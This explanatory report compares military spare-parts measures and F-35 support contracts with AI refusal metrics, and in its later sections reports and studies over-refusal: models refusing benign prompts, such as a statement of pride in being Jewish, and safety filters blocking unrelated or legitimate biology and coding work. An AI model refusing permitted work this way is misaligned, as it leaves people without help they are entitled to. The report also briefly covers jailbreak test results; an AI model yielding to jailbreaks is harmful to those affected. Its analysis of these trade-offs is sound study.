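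VMetric estimated that air stations with this stock would fill only 69% of demands from their own shelves, while availability would be 96.7%. The store in RAND's fill-rate plan, with a budget of $750,000, filled 95% of demands but still had seven aircraft on the ground. The cases involve different aircraft and assumptions, but together they show that fill rate alone can be a poor guide to availability.

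After the simulation, the researchers ran "virtual" field tests at two air stations, Cape Cod and Astoria, over three and a half months. Staff recorded each demand for the eight parts but left the stock unchanged, and the researchers worked out what would have happened with VMetric's stock of $2.9 million. At Cape Cod, backorders would have fallen from four to two. This count is a safer result than the downtime saved, for which the report gives three different sets of figures.

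At Astoria, VMetric's plan would not have changed the totals of three backorders and 541 hours of downtime. It would have prevented a ten-day shortage of a tail rotor blade but caused a ten-day shortage of a tail rotor servo. Each station had only six demands in the whole period, so one failure more or less could have changed the result. Rodriguez and Downer say that the results are not robust and that a test of six to twelve months would have been better.

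### What the old stock was aiming at

The Coast Guard study compares VMetric with past practice, not with a well-planned attempt to maximise fill rate. The Coast Guard had used formulas that set the stock of each part separately and tended to overstate how much stock was needed. The computer code that applied them also contained errors. Some of the 34% to 54% saving may therefore come from replacing a poor method with a good one, regardless of which measure the new method optimises.

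Nogueira (2017), in *Analysis of a Proposal to Implement the Readiness-Based Sparing Process*, makes a similar comparison, with the same limitation, for the Brazilian Navy. He calculated the best stock of eight engine parts for a squadron of 16 Bell 206 helicopters. The squadron's existing spares, worth $4.49 million, gave an expected availability of almost 100%, counting only those parts. A better mix would have achieved the same for $3.89 million. But the squadron's target for its helicopters was only 75%, and $1.19 million of spares would have given an expected 95%. Accepting slightly lower availability would therefore have saved much more than choosing a better mix.

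*Easy Quantification of Improved Spare Parts Inventory Policies* helps to separate the effect of better planning from the effect of the measure, because it compares two ways of planning that both use fill rate. In an item approach, every part gets the same fill rate. In a system approach, the planner aims for an average fill rate across all parts and reaches it cheaply by giving inexpensive parts high fill rates and expensive parts low ones. A store that plans part by part can therefore save money by switching to the system approach while keeping fill rate as its target.

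The RAND and Air Force studies are better evidence about the measure itself, because in both the rival plan was already designed to get a good fill rate across many parts for the money. Reaching a high average fill rate cheaply leaves the shortages among expensive parts, and an aircraft missing an essential part can't fly, whatever the part costs.

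## What a supplier can be held to: the F-35 support contracts

An air force that plans its own stock can change its measure of success whenever it likes. If it hires a company to supply the parts, it has to write the measure into a contract and live with it for years. Paying for deliveries can reward the company while aircraft stand idle. But readiness also depends on the customer's own mechanics, depots and budget, so a company paid for readiness will press for easy targets or a list of exceptions. (AI developers and the businesses that deploy their models share control in a similar way.)

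The US military has tried both approaches on the F-35, a stealth fighter. The Air Force flies the F-35A, the Marine Corps mainly the F-35B and the Navy the F-35C. Lockheed Martin builds all three. Under separate support contracts, it also runs the supply chain for everything except the engine. The F-35 Joint Program Office negotiates those contracts for the Defense Department.

### Readiness since 2021

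The main evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the mission capable rate fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. The full mission capable rate, which counts only aircraft fit for all their assigned missions, fell from 38% to 25%. Over the same period, the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800.

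The two rates can differ widely. In 2025 the Marine Corps' F-35Bs could perform at least one of their missions 54% of the time, but all of their missions only 16% of the time. A contract that pays for "readiness" therefore has to specify which rate it uses. Both rates cover only aircraft held by F-35 units, so an aircraft that a unit has handed over to a depot presumably isn't counted.

### Where the fees began

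The programme office signed one support contract with Lockheed Martin for 2020 and another for 2021 to 2023. Both offered incentive fees on top of the basic fee, some for the full mission capable rate and others for the supply of parts. The fee for the full mission capable rate rose in steps. Lockheed Martin earned 50% of the available fee in 2020 and 40% in the later years by reaching the lowest step.

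The table compares that lowest step with the full mission capable rates that the services wanted for aircraft at their home bases.

| | F-35A (Air Force) | F-35B (Marine Corps) | F-35C (Navy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee began at, 2020 | 40% | 23% | 15% |
| Fee began at, 2021 | 48% | 13% | 7% |
| Fee began at, 2022 | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Fee began at, 2023 | 52% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Services' minimum | 64% | 60% | 60% |
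| Services' objective | 72% | 75% | 75% |

GAO measures the gap from the services' objective. For the F-35A, it compares a range of 40% to 52% with an objective of 72%. The gap from the services' minimum is smaller, but it is at least 12 percentage points in every case. In 2021 Lockheed Martin could earn part of the fee for the F-35C if the aircraft was fully mission capable 7% of the time.

Programme officials told GAO that Lockheed Martin has a lot of leverage in negotiations, and that the services' requirements are higher than contractors consider possible. The officials also had to agree on one target for customers with different needs, and to do so in reasonable time. They looked for targets that would improve on current performance and that the company could reach during the contract. This ties the target to the fleet's current state, so a poor fleet gets a low target. The F-35B and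 F-35C missed the lowest step in every quarter of 2020, and the next contract lowered that step for both.

By contrast, Lockheed Martin had earned fees on the F-35A throughout 2020, and the next contract raised that variant's lowest step from 40% to 48%, then to 50% and 52%. Lockheed Martin missed that step in all nine quarters for which the fee was on offer, and the F-35A's readiness kept falling. Low thresholds therefore can't fully explain the decline. A step well above current performance may also have been a weak incentive, since it paid nothing for a small improvement, or Lockheed Martin may have been unable to do much about the rate.

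### Paying for an adjusted rate

The fees depended on a "reconciled" rate rather than the recorded one. The programme office and Lockheed Martin met each quarter to agree on this rate, which allowed for problems outside the company's control, such as delays caused by the services. The contract listed the acceptable reasons.

The adjustments were sometimes large. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2023, they raised the F-35B's rate from 18.8%, too low for any fee, to 38.2%, high enough for most of the fee. Across the three versions of the aircraft and 13 quarters, adjustments moved Lockheed Martin to a higher fee step in 19 of 39 cases. The company earned over $55 million in readiness fees, and GAO estimates that it would have earned $30 million under the recorded rates.

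GAO reviewed the reasons for the adjustments and found that they appeared valid under the contract. But an adjusted rate estimates how ready the aircraft would have been if nobody except the contractor had caused delays, not how ready they were. If the F-35B's adjustment was right, causes outside Lockheed Martin's control took away more ready time in that quarter than the aircraft actually achieved, and no fee paid to the company could have recovered much of that lost time.

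Adjustments appear to have affected supply fees much as they affected readiness fees, even though the contractor has more control over parts supply. Lockheed Martin earned over $59 million in supply fees, when the recorded figures would have earned it an estimated $30 million. In all, the programme office paid $114 million of the roughly $269 million available for 2020 to 2023, while readiness and supply performance generally stagnated or got worse.

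### A formula that changed without a record

The 2021 to 2023 contract also contained a formula for calculating fees from performance. Programme officials said they and Lockheed Martin agreed to use a different formula because the written one overstated the company's performance. GAO estimates that the change reduced the fees by $3.7 million.

Nobody recorded the agreement in a memorandum or an amendment, although federal rules call for a written change signed by both parties. When GAO asked how the office had calculated the fees, it received three different versions of the spreadsheet. GAO found typing errors and a fee multiplier that did not match other records. Officials later matched their calculations to the invoices and said they had found no sign that incorrect information had affected the payments.

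The amount is small, and the change saved the government money. But an undocumented change could as easily have cost it money, and GAO concluded that the office could not fully account for what it had paid or still owed. The change also makes GAO's estimates of the fees only approximate, because they use the written formula.

### From readiness to parts supply

All six F-35 support contracts that Lockheed Martin signed between August 2015 and December 2020 included a readiness fee based on the full mission capable rate, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025). The June 2024 contract dropped it, and the current terms, for 2025 to 2028, do not restore it.

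The main measures behind the fees since 2020 are these:

| Measure | What it describes | Years rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Full mission capable rate | Share of time an aircraft can perform all its missions | 2020–2023 |
| Gross Issue Effectiveness | How well a base's own stock meets demands | 2020–2024 |
| Customer Wait Time | How quickly the supply chain responds when the base lacks the part | 2020–2023 |
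| S-rate | Share of time an aircraft cannot perform all its missions for lack of parts | 2025–2028 |
| First Pass Effectiveness–Timed | How quickly the supply system meets demands | 2025–2028 |

Gross Issue Effectiveness is similar to fill rate. Until 2023 it was used alongside Customer Wait Time, which measures the delays that fill rate omits. The June 2024 contract kept only Gross Issue Effectiveness and set the target at 77%, down from 80% to 82% in the three previous years. Lockheed Martin earned more than $3 million tied to that target, which was one percentage point above its performance at the end of 2023. Officials told GAO that the fee was insignificant compared with the contract's value of about $1.6 billion, and that it was partly meant to keep the company engaged in talks about the next contract.

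The new measures are better. GAO calls the S-rate a supply measure, but the rate counts the condition of aircraft, and a long shortage adds more to it than a short one. That makes it much closer to supply availability than to fill rate. Because it leaves out time lost to other causes, it is also fairer to a parts supplier than the full mission capable rate. First Pass Effectiveness–Timed sounds like a window fill rate, though the published definitions don't give the time limit. For these years, the DoD Office of Inspector General also lists "No One Left Behind", which tracks whether all F-35 customers get equal support.

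The targets are still lenient. Lockheed Martin can earn fees for an S-rate between 24% and 38% (lower is better), while the programme office's own goal is 15%. In a fleet of 800, about 190 to 300 aircraft would be short of parts in the fee-earning range, compared with 120 at the programme office's goal.

If a lack of parts keeps aircraft from full capability 38% of the time, the full mission capable rate cannot exceed 62%, even if nothing else goes wrong. That is below the programme office's target of 65% by 2030. At an S-rate of 24%, the maximum is 76%, which is below the 80% that Air Force officials say they want. Officials answer that the contract is only one of the means available to them, and that they plan to reduce the S-rate to 24% by 2028 and 15% before 2030.

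GAO also objects to how the current contract treats maintenance. The programme office says it chose supply measures because Lockheed Martin has more control over parts than over readiness. The earlier measure, the full mission capable rate, counted things the company did not control. For example, a shortage of depot capacity can keep an aircraft down even when the part arrives on time. But Lockheed Martin also plans and manages much of the maintenance, including work at depots where the government provides the buildings and labour. The new measures leave this work out, and no fee in the contract depends directly on how well the company does it.

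Lockheed Martin only partly controls even the S-rate, because meeting the targets depends on large government purchases of spares. If the programme office doesn't deliver the spares by certain dates, it and Lockheed Martin may adjust the results again, and the company could earn part of the fee at a worse S-rate.

### $1.7 billion without a deduction

The DoD Office of Inspector General examined the June 2024 contract and found that by July 2025 the department had paid Lockheed Martin $1.7 billion under it, with no deduction for performance, although readiness had fallen short of the services' minimums. In fiscal year 2024, F-35s were available to fly only 50% of the time on average. The auditors list requirements and results separately for training, home-based, deployed and test aircraft. The fleet met one of the 32 requirements for which there were data.

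Only $3.89 million of the $1.7 billion, or about 0.2%, was incentive fees, and the rest was the price of the support itself. The auditors object that the government had no way to pay less. Its inspectors knew that readiness was too low but could not formally demand corrective action, because the contract did not require any particular level of readiness.

The same was true of some tasks that were much more clearly Lockheed Martin's responsibility. When a unit reports a problem that could kill someone or destroy an aircraft, the programme's instructions call for a first response from the contractor within 12 hours. The June 2024 contract left out this deadline, so the company was not obliged to meet it. Response time matters to the customer and is largely under the supplier's control, so it is an obvious term to include in a contract. The department agreed to add such terms, probably in the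 contract that begins in 2029.

Officials rejected the proposal to either tie incentives to the services' readiness requirements or obtain waivers from the services. They said that the existing measures were the most appropriate way to hold Lockheed Martin accountable, that changing them would take long negotiations, and that the services would soon take over responsibility for support. The auditors were not persuaded, because the contract will remain the main means of getting results until that transfer is complete.

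A more basic problem in the audit is that the customer was poorly placed to check the quarterly performance data, which Lockheed Martin supplied. Of the 24 government representatives assigned to oversee the contract, 23 said they did not oversee performance requirements or incentive measures, and half had trouble getting access to the systems or data they needed. Most did not track cannibalisation either. One Navy squadron took 89 parts from F-35Cs in four months, which takes up mechanics' time and can damage parts. The S-rate would count the stripped aircraft but not the extra labour.

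Even a perfect measure might not have changed much, because the incentive fees were so small. The $269 million on offer for 2020 to 2023 was less than 3% of the two contracts' combined value of $9.9 billion. Neither audit tests whether a larger share would have worked better.

### How much the measures explain

Readiness fees are not an obvious fix, because the military was already paying them from 2021 to 2023, when the full mission capable rate fell from 38% to 30%. A defender of the fees could fairly reply that the thresholds were so low and the adjustments so large that the government was hardly paying for readiness at all. That reply is strong for the F-35B and F-35C but weaker for the F-35A, on which the contractor earned no readiness fee after 2020.

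The 2025 figures also provide almost no evidence about whether the S-rate is a good measure. The mission capable rate fell by ten percentage points that year, the largest annual drop between 2021 and 2025. But the two sides didn't agree on the new supply measures until August, and the interim terms in force since December 2024 contained no performance incentives.

Air Force officials gave other reasons for it. They had accepted new aircraft that could not yet perform their missions because the software was late, and they also faced parts shortages and corrosion. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, jets with the delayed upgrade could at first make only basic training flights. The software delay fell outside the support contract, but Lockheed Martin may have had some control over it, since the company also builds the aircraft.

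Other causes had more to do with the government. The programme office admits that it underestimated how many spares the fleet would need, and that it and the services bought aircraft before building enough capacity to repair them. It also found failures in providing the parts, equipment, data and staff for corrosion work. For fiscal year 2026, funding was more than $2 billion short of the $9.8 billion the office says it needed. More money would not have solved everything, because a 2025 Lockheed Martin study found 48 parts that suppliers could not make fast enough, including the canopy, which is among the main causes of grounded aircraft.

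The customer's priorities also affect availability. In fiscal year 2024, the Air Force's deployed F-35As were fully mission capable 67% of the time and its training F-35As 14%, under the same support contract. Some of that gap may reflect which aircraft the Air Force chose to deploy. But it is also consistent with what Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group, told the magazine, that the jet performs when it gets priority for parts, experienced mechanics and attention.

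The F-35's history cannot isolate the effect of the measures, because no similar fleet flew under a different contract, and the fleet's size, software, funding, targets and fees all changed within a few years. The engine offers a partial comparison. Its maker, Pratt & Whitney, has met its support targets since 2022, after responding to problems that GAO had raised. But engines have their own supply problems, and Pratt & Whitney's record is only impressive if its targets are demanding.

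There is stronger evidence for a narrower point, that whichever measure the programme office chose, it agreed to start paying at a level well below what the services needed. A better measure would not have fixed that. GAO suggests possible remedies including penalties for poor performance, thresholds closer to the services' requirements, and dropping incentive fees altogether.

### The replies and the next contracts

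The programme office accepted GAO's findings and fully supported all three recommendations, including better incentives and stricter financial controls, according to a spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *As F-35 readiness lags, Pentagon seeks $13.7 billion boost*. Lockheed Martin pointed to more than $2 billion it had recently advanced to speed up the supply of spare parts. It did not address the findings about fees in its statement, which also appears in Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

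Later that month the head of the programme office, Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, testified to senators that readiness was at its lowest level on record (Scanlon, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*). His office estimates that reaching its 2030 goals will cost $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal year 2031, and it expects readiness to get worse before it improves.

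In October the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a proposed ten-year framework for 850 more F-35s. It covers support as well as production (Singsit, 2026, *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production*). Congress still has to approve and fund it (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*). The current support terms run through 2028, and the programme office is preparing to start work on the next contracts.

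## Refusal and harm as separate rates

An F-35 contract that pays for "readiness" has to specify which readiness rate it uses. A contract that limits "refusals" by an AI system would likewise have to specify which refusals count, because the customer wants the system to refuse some requests.

### Two rates with different denominators

The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content. Both are conditional probabilities, which means that each covers only one kind of request:

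over-refusal rate = P(refusal | benign request)

harmful compliance rate = P(harmful answer | harmful request)

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use these definitions and sort replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. A model can give a safe answer to a harmful request, for instance by correcting a false premise. The harmful compliance rate can therefore be lower than the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

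The raw refusal rate is the share of all requests that a model refuses, so it counts correct and mistaken refusals together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A model that refuses only those 100 has a raw refusal rate of 10%, and so does a model that answers all of them and refuses 100 benign requests.

The raw rate also depends on who is asking. If h is the harmful share of requests,

raw refusal rate = (1 − h) × over-refusal rate + h × share of harmful requests refused

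A model that refuses 2% of benign requests and 95% of harmful ones has a raw refusal rate of 48.5% on a test set that is half harmful. In live use, where perhaps 1% of requests are harmful, the same behavior produces a raw rate of about 3%, and two thirds of those refusals are of benign requests.

### A threshold model

A simple model shows why the two errors pull against each other. Suppose a system gives every request a score for how dangerous it looks and refuses any request that scores above a threshold, t. Scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for harmful requests follow N(d,1), so d measures how well the system separates the two kinds. Assume also that every harmful request below the threshold gets a harmful answer. Then

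over-refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)

harmful compliance rate = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Separation, d | Threshold, t | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

The rows with a separation of 2 lie on one trade-off curve. A provider can move along it by changing the threshold, but reducing one error increases the other. The provider needs a system with a separation of 4, which is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, to get both errors down to 2.3%. Such a system might classify a question about killing a Python process as a question about software.

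If both error rates fall, the system has improved the trade-off between them. If one falls and the other rises, a change of threshold could fully explain the result. When a provider publishes only one of the two rates, customers therefore cannot tell whether its model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or merely stricter.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real systems can help with part of a request, and they may be stricter about weapons than about tax evasion. People who want harmful help also try to disguise their requests as innocent, which moves the harmful scores towards the benign ones. The separation measured on a fixed set of prompts may therefore shrink as they adapt.

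### XSTest and OR-Bench

Current over-refusal testing largely began with two 2024 prompt sets, XSTest (Röttger et al.) and OR-Bench (Cui et al.). XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 similarly structured unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts use a word with two meanings, and others use violent language figuratively or ask about historical events. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse many of the safe prompts, and one that ignores danger will answer the unsafe ones.

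OR-Bench is much larger. The version that Al Hasan and Biswas used has 80,359 benign prompts and 655 toxic ones, in ten categories that include violence, privacy and self-harm. The benign prompts superficially resemble dangerous requests, so a model's over-refusal rate on OR-Bench is a poor guide to how often it refuses ordinary requests.

### Twenty-one models on the same prompts

In their audit, published in May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas gave both sets to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They also used ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts on 13 demographic groups, and half of the prompts are toxic. BOLD has 7,201 benign prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The models produced more than 7.1 million replies, which two AI judges labelled.

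The table gives the OR-Bench results highlighted in the audit. The last two columns show the threshold and separation that would produce each pair of error rates in the threshold model, and are not from the audit.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied threshold | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 2.4 | 5.4 |
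| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 1.3 | – |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mainly in strictness. DeepSeek refuses almost no benign prompts but gives harmful content in response to nearly three in ten toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, is poor at telling benign prompts from toxic ones. It refuses two fifths of the benign prompts and still gives harmful answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen has low rates of both errors, so a model can have a low rate of one without a high rate of the other.

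The implied values are rough, partly because the threshold model doesn't allow for a safe answer to a harmful request. Falcon has no implied separation because it gave no harmful answers, but with only 655 toxic prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 0.5%.

A model's rates also depend heavily on the test. Airavata refused 40.70% of benign prompts on OR-Bench but only 1.56% on XSTest, where Llama-3-8B refused 4.22%. A customer who saw only the XSTest results would think Airavata was less likely than Llama-3-8B to refuse harmless requests.

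Most of the 21 models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and all are old by the standards of late 2026. The audit leaves out the proprietary models that many businesses use, and all its prompts are in English. It is good evidence that a model can make one error often and the other rarely, but its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

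### No correlation, but still a trade-off

Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmful compliance fell in a straight line as over-refusal rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to its vulnerability to harmful requests, and that the two errors do not trade off in any predictable way.

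The first conclusion follows from their figures, at least for these models. The second goes too far if it means that a provider can make a given model stricter without increasing over-refusal. Suppose there are four hypothetical systems. Two have a separation of 2. One of these is strict, with 50% over-refusal and 2.3% harmful compliance, and the other is lenient, with 2.3% over-refusal and 50% harmful compliance. The third has a separation of 4 and makes each error 2.3% of the time. The fourth can't tell harmful requests from benign ones and gets half of each wrong. The correlation between the two error rates across these systems is zero, yet making any one of them stricter would increase its over-refusal and reduce its harmful compliance.

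The correlation disappears because two effects cancel out. Stricter systems make more of one error and fewer of the other, which pushes the correlation negative, while less skilled systems make more of both, which pushes it positive.

Something similar seems to have happened in the audit, where Airavata did badly on both counts. Recalculating the OR-Bench correlation from the published results without Airavata gives about −0.38. That points towards a trade-off, although with so few models a value of that size could still be due to chance. (The full results list 22 models, not 21, so small differences from the published correlation are to be expected.)

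Successive versions of one model come closer to showing what a developer faces. These are the OR-Bench results for three generations of Qwen, all of about the same size:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

From the first version to the second, harmful answers fell and wrongful refusals rose, as would happen if the developers had only made the model stricter. The third version reduced wrongful refusals without increasing harmful answers, which requires a better trade-off between the two. The final drop in harmful answers, from 0.33% to 0.16%, is a difference of about one prompt, too small to mean much.

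The Llama models moved in the other direction. Between Llama-2-7B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 10.38% to 0.26%, while harmful compliance rose from zero to 4.36%. This also weakens the audit's claim that refusal behaviour is stable within model families, for which the audit's own tests were not statistically significant. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of strictness, because developers change many things between versions. A direct test would vary the strictness of a single model and hold everything else constant.

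### Judges agree about refusals more than about harm

The audit's two judges were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, which come from different developers. The over-refusal rates they measured were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate was 8.61% under one judge and 8.71% under the other, while its harmful compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference.

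The disagreements were mostly about replies that gave indirect help or added a disclaimer. Deciding whether a model declined is fairly easy, but deciding whether a hedged answer is harmful requires judging how much detail is too much. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend using several different judges, which would at least reveal such disagreements. If a contract limited harmful compliance to 0.5%, this Llama model would pass under one judge and fail under the other.

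They also checked the judges by hand, but the result is hard to use because the reported figures conflict. One author reviewed 50 XSTest replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50. The appendix also reports that the two judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to review.

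### Differences between demographic groups

An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for some subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the benign ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people. In one example from the audit, someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. A refusal like this fails a member of the group that the safety training was presumably meant to protect.

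Comparing refusal rates between groups requires the same care as interpreting raw refusal rates. If a larger share of the prompts about one group are toxic, a model will refuse prompts about that group more often even if it treats every group alike. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore estimate what each group's refusal rate would be if all groups had the same mix of toxic and benign prompts. For Llama-3-8B, this adjustment changed the refusal rate by up to 1.16 percentage points.

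Their best-known finding about harmful answers, that models protect racial and religious groups well but consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people, is less secure. The detailed results support the weaker claim that the least protected group varies from model to model. Airavata fits the reported pattern for mental disability, with harmful compliance of 8.99%, compared with 5.66% for the next-worst group, but most of the other models do not. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for mental disability, 0.05%, and its highest for Jewish people, 0.59%. A customer who serves a particular community would have to check the figures for that community.

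### When rewording changes the answer

An over-refusal rate also treats each prompt as a separate case, although users often rephrase a request that fails. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied cases where a model accepts one wording of a harmless request and refuses another. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and two similar sets, generated five rewordings of each, and filtered the results to about 10,000 prompts.

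One paper compares each prompt that a model refused with the five most similar prompts that it accepted. It scores how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, based on the meanings of individual words, the model's predictions and how unlikely the text was according to the model. The paper's "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

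Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but the confusion rate was 41% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. Qwen's refusals were far more consistent by this measure, a difference that an over-refusal rate alone would not show.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Mistral's average score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, so much of the gap comes from where the cut-off falls. The test for whether two prompts had the same meaning was also fairly loose, so some of the "paraphrases" may have asked for slightly different things. Still, the basic pattern fits the threshold model, in which a new wording shifts a request's score slightly and changes the outcome only for the minority of requests near the threshold.

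Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. Llama-2-7B refused 59% of the prompts in this study, compared with 10.38% of the benign OR-Bench prompts in the later audit. Anonto and colleagues put each prompt inside a standard safety instruction, to imitate a moderated service, and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. The prompts differed too, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the gap.

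### What recent system cards report

Newer models are much more capable, and their developers test for both errors before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement (at least one thing gets better and nothing gets worse), which puts Astra on a better curve in the threshold model.

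OpenAI's main measure for harmful requests is the safe completion rate, the share of replies that its policies allow. A reply can pass by refusing or by helping only with the harmless part. OpenAI tests the model without the surrounding filters. It modelled the test conversations on difficult ones from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

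That choice of cases makes the test sensitive, but it also favours the newer model. If a tester collects prompts on which an old model failed, a new model that is no better overall will usually do better on them, because it makes its mistakes on different prompts. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It says the earlier models' lower scores are expected, since the prompts were made to defeat them.

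On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate alone could reflect either better judgement or a stricter threshold. Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests, which makes better judgement more likely, but that finding comes from a different and broader set of prompts.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, are more mixed. Anthropic reported that the model rarely refused benign requests but gave harmless replies to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly when the subject was illegal drugs. Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

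Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that could take actions on a computer as well as write replies. It helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. A lower threshold for complying with requests would produce this pattern. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in live use, so customers would see fewer harmful answers and probably more refusals.

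*Section 8*, a summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% on harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. About 2.2% of Mythos Preview's replies to these requests were therefore harmful, nearly three times the rate of about 0.8% for Opus 4.6. When errors are rare, the error rate is easier to interpret than the success rate.

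The two companies' figures can't be compared fairly, because each company wrote its own prompts, policies and grading instructions. OpenAI warns against comparing even its own scores across system cards, since the tests change over time.

### What filters cost

Filters around a model can reduce harmful answers without changing the model. In 2025, Anthropic reported results for an early version of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. One filter checks what the user sends and another checks what the model writes. In a test with synthetic jailbreak prompts, the filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic reported that a version announced in January 2026 refused 0.05% of harmless traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

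The filters on Claude Fable 5, released five months later with a deliberately wide margin, covered more subjects than the earlier filters and intervened far more often. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions includes justified interventions and counts whole sessions instead of single requests, so it is not an over-refusal rate. It is also an average across all users, so it is a poor guide to the rate for a customer in a restricted field, such as a laboratory that asks mostly about biology.

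Outside testers reported much higher rates. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that accepted answers from the weaker model that takes over after an intervention, and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, published only blended scores that included the weaker model's answers.

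Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a later pair, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives an unusually clear measure of how much safeguards can lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity filters intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

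Providers can also set different thresholds for different people. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic refuses less for vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they can apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical work. Knowing who is asking helps to separate requests that look identical, so this can reduce both errors, provided that the vetting is sound.

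What counts as an error still depends on who defines it. Anthropic describes false positives as uses that a filter is not intended to block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic relaxed the model's biology filters in August, it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If a filter blocks a toxicologist's work on an antidote, her employer would call that a wrongful refusal, but it would not be a false positive by Anthropic's definition.

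## Which AI measures correspond to fill rate and to availability

Like a parts store, a deployed AI system either meets a request at once or leaves the person without what they asked for. This suggests treating the share of benign requests that the system answers at once as its fill rate, and operation without harm as its availability.

Fill rate has a fairly close counterpart in AI systems, which is the share of benign requests answered immediately. If a system wrongly refuses 2% of benign requests, that share is 98%. Like fill rate, it is a process measure, and it does not measure what happens next to the people whose requests were refused.

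The mapping for availability is flawed because it would give a perfect score to a system that refuses every request and so does no harm. But an air base whose store never issued a part would soon have no aircraft fit to fly, so its availability would fall to zero.

### One goal in logistics, two errors in AI

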